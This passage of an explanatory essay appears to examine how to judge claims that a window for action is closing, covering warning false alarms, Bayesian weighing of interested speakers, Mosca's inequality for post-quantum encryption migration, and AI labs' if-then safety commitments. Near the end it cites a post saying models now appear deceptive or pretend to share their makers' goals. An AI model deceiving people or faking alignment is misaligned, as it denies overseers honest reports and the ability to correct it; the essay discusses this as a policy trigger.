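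This suggests that a forecaster can reduce the harm from false alarms without issuing fewer warnings. The result may not fully apply to AI, because the participants got feedback after every decision, while the public hears conflicting claims about AGI from many people and may have to wait years to learn who was right. One group's failed prediction could also damage the reputation of groups that didn't make it.

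### Choosing a date and a probability

When a disaster would be much worse than the precautions against it, most good warnings will turn out to be false alarms. Suppose salting the roads costs $1,000 and a night of untreated ice costs $6,000. The town should salt whenever the chance of ice is above one in six, even though at those odds five out of six treatments will be unnecessary. If forecasters warned only when they were almost certain of ice, the town would have fewer false alarms but more accidents.

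The same goes for repeated warnings. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is still a 35% chance that it won't happen in ten years. Ten years without it would discredit a forecaster who said every January that it would happen that year, but would be only weak evidence against one who put the chance at 10% each time.

A year in a title is easier to remember than a probability, and *AI 2027* might have reached fewer people without the year. But readers took the most likely year for a confident prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a correction to the introduction seven months after publication, but by then many people had read or heard about the story. If the introduction had given the medians next to the year from the start, newspapers would have been less likely to confuse them.

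A forecaster also needs to define what will happen by the date. Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned that America was losing its lead but didn't say how to tell when it was gone, so nobody could have shown in 1986 that it was too late to act. The AI Futures Project's milestones are better, although outsiders would struggle to check whether a company would rather dismiss all its engineers than stop using AI.

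Mowshowitz also advises people planning around such a date to avoid plans that need more time than we may have, and plans with no fallback if the crucial events don't happen in 2027. A company that protects its models from theft this winter will benefit whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2035. A student who leaves university because there is no time to finish a degree may be right about 2027, but will be much worse off if superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2035.

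## Tests for telling a real deadline from a manufactured one

A reader can turn the five premises of a closing-window argument into six questions:

1. What closes the window, and can anyone observe it? (premise 2)
2. Who controls the date? (premise 2)
3. What exactly would we lose, and could we get it back? (premises 1 and 3)
4. What would we learn by waiting, and when? (premise 5)
5. Is there a reversible first step? (premises 4 and 5)
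6. Does an equally good argument point to the opposite action? (premise 4)

These questions need judgement, because a real deadline can do badly on one of them and a sales trick can do well.

### What closes the window and who controls the date

A good answer to the first question names a process and something observable that would be different if the process weren't happening. For example, frost kills tomatoes, and anyone can check for frost with a thermometer. But a customer who hears that an industry has reached an "inflection point" isn't given any way to check the claim.

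The question is hard to answer for warnings about hidden events. A spy who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice. Someone who warns of such theft can still suggest an indirect check, such as hiring people to try to break in. If the speaker accepts no possible observation as evidence against the warning, the listener learns nothing about timing from it. Anything measured also has to bear on the claimed deadline. Public figures show that spending on AI is rising, but they don't show that latecomers will be unable to catch up.

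A customer can test whether the seller controls a deadline by asking for another week. If the seller agrees, the deadline was false. A refusal proves much less, because a bluffing seller also has a reason to refuse.

A date that officials chose may still depend on something they can't control. A flood agency that tells residents to leave by noon could have chosen eleven, but the flood is coming either way. Residents who learn that the time is somewhat arbitrary should still leave.

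### What we would lose and what we would learn

A useful test is to ask the speaker what exactly would be worse if we acted a year late. If the answer is "We would lose our lead", we also need to know what the lead is for and whether anyone has regained one like it. If we would lose a year's profits, we can compare that with the downsides of hurrying.

People sometimes fail to recover what they could in principle. A town could rebuild a theatre it has demolished, for example, but towns rarely do. How often people in the same position have recovered a loss is therefore better evidence of whether it can be reversed than whether recovery seems possible. Humanity has recovered from every catastrophe so far, but that doesn't show it would recover from the worst ones, because nobody would be here to record a failure.

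A call for more research can be as empty as a manufactured deadline. A person who wants to wait should therefore be able to name the evidence they are waiting for, when it should arrive and which decision it would change. If every possible result would lead to the same decision, there is no reason to wait for it.

However, this question doesn't fully account for surprises, because waiting sometimes teaches us things nobody thought to ask about. This is a stronger reason to wait in a field where discoveries come every month than in one where little has changed for years.

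### First steps and opposite conclusions

Asking for a reversible first step tests both the argument for urgency and the sincerity of the person making it. A vendor who believes a company needs AI quickly should be willing to sell it a one-month trial. A vendor who will accept only a three-year contract is probably using the deadline to get it signed.

Speakers can also describe a large step as a small one. A "temporary" ban may have no end date, and a "pilot" may move all of a company's records into a system that can't export them. Readers can check for this by asking how much money and time it would take to undo the step. The step also has to preserve the opportunity that the speaker says is closing.

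To answer the last question, a reader can keep the stakes and the deadline but reverse the recommendation. "The next two years will decide who controls AI, so we must build it faster" sounds about as convincing as "The next two years will decide who controls AI, so we must stop building it." Choosing between them depends on what each speaker left out, such as whether a rival would also stop.

Two opposite arguments can sound equally good even when one is better. People in a burning house can argue for running downstairs before the stairs collapse, or for staying put because of the smoke. Anyone who gives up on deciding between them has in effect chosen to stay. Comparing the arguments shows where we need evidence, which in this case a firefighter may have.

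### How much an interested speaker's word is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to weigh claims from speakers who gain from being believed. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a window is closing. A seller says it is closing in 95% of cases where it is, and in 90% of cases where it isn't. Hearing the seller's claim should raise the listener's estimate only to about 21%.

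In 1,000 such cases, the window is closing in 200, and the seller says so in 190 of them. The seller also says so in 720 of the 800 cases where it isn't closing. Only 190 of the 910 warnings are true, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate that the window is closing from 20% to about 21%.

Now take a source that says "closing" 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. It gives 160 true warnings and 160 false ones, so a listener who hears one puts the chance that it is true at 50%. This source misses more real deadlines than the seller does, but its warnings are much more informative because they are four times as likely when the deadline is real.

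If the seller admits there is no hurry, the chance falls to 11%. The admission changes the listener's estimate much more than the warning did.

The same calculation applies to campaigners. An organisation founded to warn about AI will rarely announce that the danger has passed, even if everyone who works there is honest. Its warnings deserve more weight if it has sometimes given reassuring news, as the AI Futures Project did when it moved its forecasts later. Campaigners who have never judged a model safe and accelerationists who have never judged a safety rule worthwhile are equally uninformative.

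AI laboratories are harder to judge because a warning about powerful AI also advertises their products. Spending their own money on a precaution is better evidence. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies would replace vulnerable encryption on their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Suppose a laboratory would do this 60% of the time if the danger were close and 10% of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance that the danger was close should then raise that estimate to 60%. Those rates are guesses, and a promise to spend money is weaker evidence than actual spending. Even actual spending would only show what the companies believe, and they could be wrong.

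Agreement about a deadline is weaker evidence than it seems if the speakers rely on each other. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a deadline is real, and each of two sources would announce it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Hearing both should raise the listener's estimate to 80% if the sources are independent, but only to 50% if the second just repeats the first. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, supported a US government call to change encryption. The companies have their own experts, but the statement offers no new evidence, so it should not count as eight separate confirmations.

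This reasoning applies when the listener has only the speaker's word. If a seller provides a proof, the listener should check it, and the seller's motives matter much less. A low probability can also be enough to justify a cheap precaution. A town that salts its roads whenever the chance of ice exceeds one in six should salt them at 20%, before the salt merchant calls, and at 21%, after the call, so the call doesn't change the decision.

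### A real deadline: changing the world's encryption

Much of the internet relies on encryption that ordinary computers can't break in any reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. As far as the public knows, nobody has built one large enough. The mathematician Michele Mosca argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that organisations should change their encryption before anyone does, and sooner still if they have secrets to keep for a long time. Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, gives a rule for when to worry, now called Mosca's inequality:

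*X* + *Y* > *Z*

where

- *X* is the number of years the data must stay secret,
- *Y* is the number of years it will take to change the encryption,
- *Z* is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption.

The rule works because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them later. An organisation sends its last message under the old encryption *Y* years from now, and that message has to stay secret for another *X* years. If the code-breaking computer arrives in less than *X* + *Y* years, the spy can read the message while it still needs to be secret.

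Let *Z* be 12 years. A payment company needs to keep card data secret for 8 years and can change its encryption in 2. Since 8 + 2 is 10, it can wait two years before starting. A hospital needs to keep a young patient's records secret for 50 years and needs 4 years to change its encryption. It fails the test by 42 years, and would fail even if it could make the change immediately.

That doesn't make it too late for the hospital. Each year it delays, a spy can collect another year of records, so its loss grows steadily, as with the dripping tap, except that nobody can take back what a spy has recorded. The payment company can wait two years before it starts to lose too. The same computer therefore creates a distant deadline for the payment company and a continuing loss for the hospital. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026)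 similarly argues against a single timetable for everyone. It gives payment data 5 to 10 years of secrecy, while some government secrets need 75.

Encryption methods also produce digital signatures, which prove, for example, that a software update came from the manufacturer. Recording a signature today doesn't help anyone forge one in the past, so *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026) calculates the time left for signatures separately from the time left for secrets. Signatures can be just as urgent, though, because a controller in a power station may stay in use for 20 years, and engineers may be unable to update the way it checks them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government secrets, warned in December that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

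Nobody knows *Z*. Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, who put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. An organisation whose *X* and *Y* added up to 10 years therefore had roughly a 28–49% chance of exposing some of its data. *GAUGE* (2026) shows that Mosca's inequality is a special case of a more general rule, in which an organisation acts once the probability is high enough.

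An official deadline therefore reflects a judgement about how much risk to accept. In June 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to protect secrets in their most important systems with new encryption by the end of 2030, and to replace digital signatures by the end of 2031 (The Hacker News, 2026). The previous target was 2035. If an agency sends a medical record under the old encryption on the last day of 2030, and the record must stay private for 50 years, it is safe only if nobody can break that encryption before 2081.

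Mosca co-founded evolutionQ, which sells help with changing encryption, a conflict of interest that the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* declares. In a 2017 talk he predicted that within 6 to 24 months, having a plan for quantum risk would set organisations apart, which sounds like adopt-now marketing. But anyone can check the inequality without trusting him, and he also warned that rushing *Y* would be expensive and lead to insecure systems. In 2015 he gave a one in seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, by 2026. Apparently no one has, which was the more likely outcome under his forecast.

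*On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) points out that the inequality ignores what it costs a spy to store the messages, and whether breaking one key opens a single conversation or a whole archive. A foreign ministry should assume that someone is storing its messages, but a family that streams films probably doesn't need to.

### Why doubts about the new standards weren't a reason to wait

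In November 2026, there was a good argument for delaying the switch to new encryption. Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind two of the new US standards. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had already warned against relying on ideal lattices, which are closely related. If the new encryption might be weak, perhaps people should keep using the old encryption until researchers know more.

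A panel of cryptographers rejected this in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the attack would take far more computation than previously known attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be nowhere near enough to break the smallest versions of the standards. A far smaller quantum computer could break the encryption most people still use, so waiting would leave them with weaker protection.

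The panel advised continuing the change but expected researchers to improve the attack. It encouraged organisations to combine methods based on different mathematics and to build systems in which they can replace one method quickly. Making methods quick to replace is a useful first step whichever one fails. If a replacement takes one year instead of five, a company with secrets to keep for five years needs six years' notice instead of ten.

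On December 3, NIST (2026), the agency that sets the US standards, said it remained confident in them. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the change, starting with critical and high-risk systems. This was stronger than the panel's advice. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use, which was another reason to hurry. Anthropic says the weaknesses don't affect the new standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies are keeping the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much sooner *Z* might come.

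Officials also distinguished between hurrying and panicking. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The head of Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations with sensitive data or complicated systems to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users. A security executive at Keyfactor, a vendor, said companies should start now. A vendor would probably say that anyway, but a hospital can check the advice against its own *X* and *Y*.

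People still disagree about how fast to go. In the spring, Valsorda (2026) announced in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that he had changed his mind and wanted the work finished by 2029. To save time, he advised against signatures that combine an old method with a new one. Anthropic's attack doesn't by itself refute him, because a quantum computer able to run it could break the old method too. Combining two different new methods might help, but it would take longer to build. If everyone chooses the quickest option, a single discovery could affect all of them.

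The deadline for replacing the old encryption holds up well. The process that creates it is understood, nobody can postpone it by making an announcement, and the theft of a secret can't be undone. An organisation can begin by listing where it uses the old encryption, without committing to anything. It would learn more about the new methods by waiting, but if the system it installs can be replaced, it can learn that after it has started. An organisation with short-lived secrets and easily updated software can reasonably take its time.

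### Four claims about AI

Here are the same premises applied to four claims from earlier sections: that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion, that America must race to beat China, that workers must get rich before they join a permanent underclass, and that software companies have three to six months to settle an AI agent strategy.

| Premise | Prepare for an explosion | Race China | Escape the underclass | Settle an agent strategy |
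|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acting can help | Yes, it would give earlier warning | Yes, if America keeps control of the AI | Yes, owners gain if machines replace workers | Perhaps, though most adopters report little profit |
| 2. The window is closing | Plausible, since AI is speeding up research | Doubtful, with little sign that China is racing | Uncertain, since some jobs may still need people | Weak, with no reason for that number of months |
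| 3. The chance won't return | Only if people can no longer correct mistakes | Only if a lead becomes decisive | Weak, since taxes could share wealth later | Weak for most firms, since the tools stay on sale |
| 4. The action fits | Strong for company reports, weaker for emergency powers | Weak, since speed may provoke a rival | Fair for regular saving, poor for borrowing to buy shares | Weak, since a strategy may soon be out of date |
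| 5. Waiting costs more than it teaches | Strong, since little will be learned without reports | Weak, since talks might show whether China would hold back | Fair for saving, since savers can change course | Weak, since better tools and rivals' results keep arriving |

The claim about preparation does best, mostly because Chan and colleagues ask for so little. Their proposals would be worth adopting even if premise 3 were false. The same answers wouldn't justify a permanent ban, which would need much stronger support for premises 3 and 4.

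Someone who thinks superintelligence would let one country disarm all the others will rate premise 3 of the race argument higher, but still has to explain why America should build faster and not just protect what it has. The software executive should find out whether customers are leaving, which would be a better guide than a research firm's number.

A now-or-never argument needs all five premises. If each were 80% likely and they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 33%. The premises are often connected, so the true figure could be higher.

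### Deciding in advance what would trigger action

People who disagree about whether a deadline is real may still be able to agree on what would convince them. One way to do this is with if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop for AI in 2023 and explained in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready.

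Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six AI abilities that developers might need to prepare for. The main example is giving good advice on weapons of mass destruction. The person asking has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Under the proposal, if the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%, the developer must reliably prevent users from getting that advice and make the model very hard for terrorists to steal.

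Someone who expects the ability next year can support this because the protections would come then. Someone who thinks the ability will never arrive can support it too, because the developer would only have to pay for tests. People who choose the trigger while calm are also less likely to talk themselves out of it later.

The trigger also has to come early enough. If tests take nine months to show that a model is dangerous and protections take another six to build, a model that enters wide use twelve months after testing begins will go three months without protections. Karnofsky's remedy is to leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near. In this example, the developer would have to start building protections at least three months before the tests finished, and would sometimes build them for a model that turned out to be harmless.

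### What happened to Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. It could no longer make a good case that its models weren't dangerous, although it hadn't shown that they were. Karnofsky (2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) thinks the policy led the company to build defences it wouldn't otherwise have built. He has worked on the policy full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but he is also frank about what went wrong.

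The evidence never became clear. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Those tests don't show whether a model could help someone in a real laboratory. Laboratory studies could show more, but they took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line that AI would cross early enough for the world to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade the world to act.

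In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies might take the lead. This is the race argument applied to companies. Earlier versions of the policy had an escape clause for such a case, and Karnofsky's 2024 article recommended including one, but many people had still thought the promise was firm. One commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

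Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they welcome its new reports on overall risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz also appreciates the honesty but describes the change as basically giving up on hard commitments.

The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to notice that it had reached a trigger, because noticing could have forced it to pause. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect Anthropic's models from governments' spies within about two years without slowing down drastically. The commitment worked when the response was difficult but manageable, and failed when the response might have left the company unable to keep up with competitors. A stronger version would let outsiders judge whether a model had reached the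 trigger, and a law would have to bind competitors too.

It would also need a rule for unclear results. Treating an unclear result as though the trigger had been reached was sensible when that meant better filters on dangerous questions. The same rule for a pause could stop a company for years on evidence that nobody finds convincing, while the opposite rule could let it continue until a disaster provided the evidence.

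*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests holding companies to the triggers people might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its makers' goals. The post argues that companies should pause because models have now met, or nearly met, this trigger and others on its list. This is a useful check on the habit of moving the line whenever AI reaches it. But someone who writes the list afterwards can easily include the triggers that AI has reached and forget the others. A list written in 2020 would show which warnings people thought important then, though not whether they would have acted on them.
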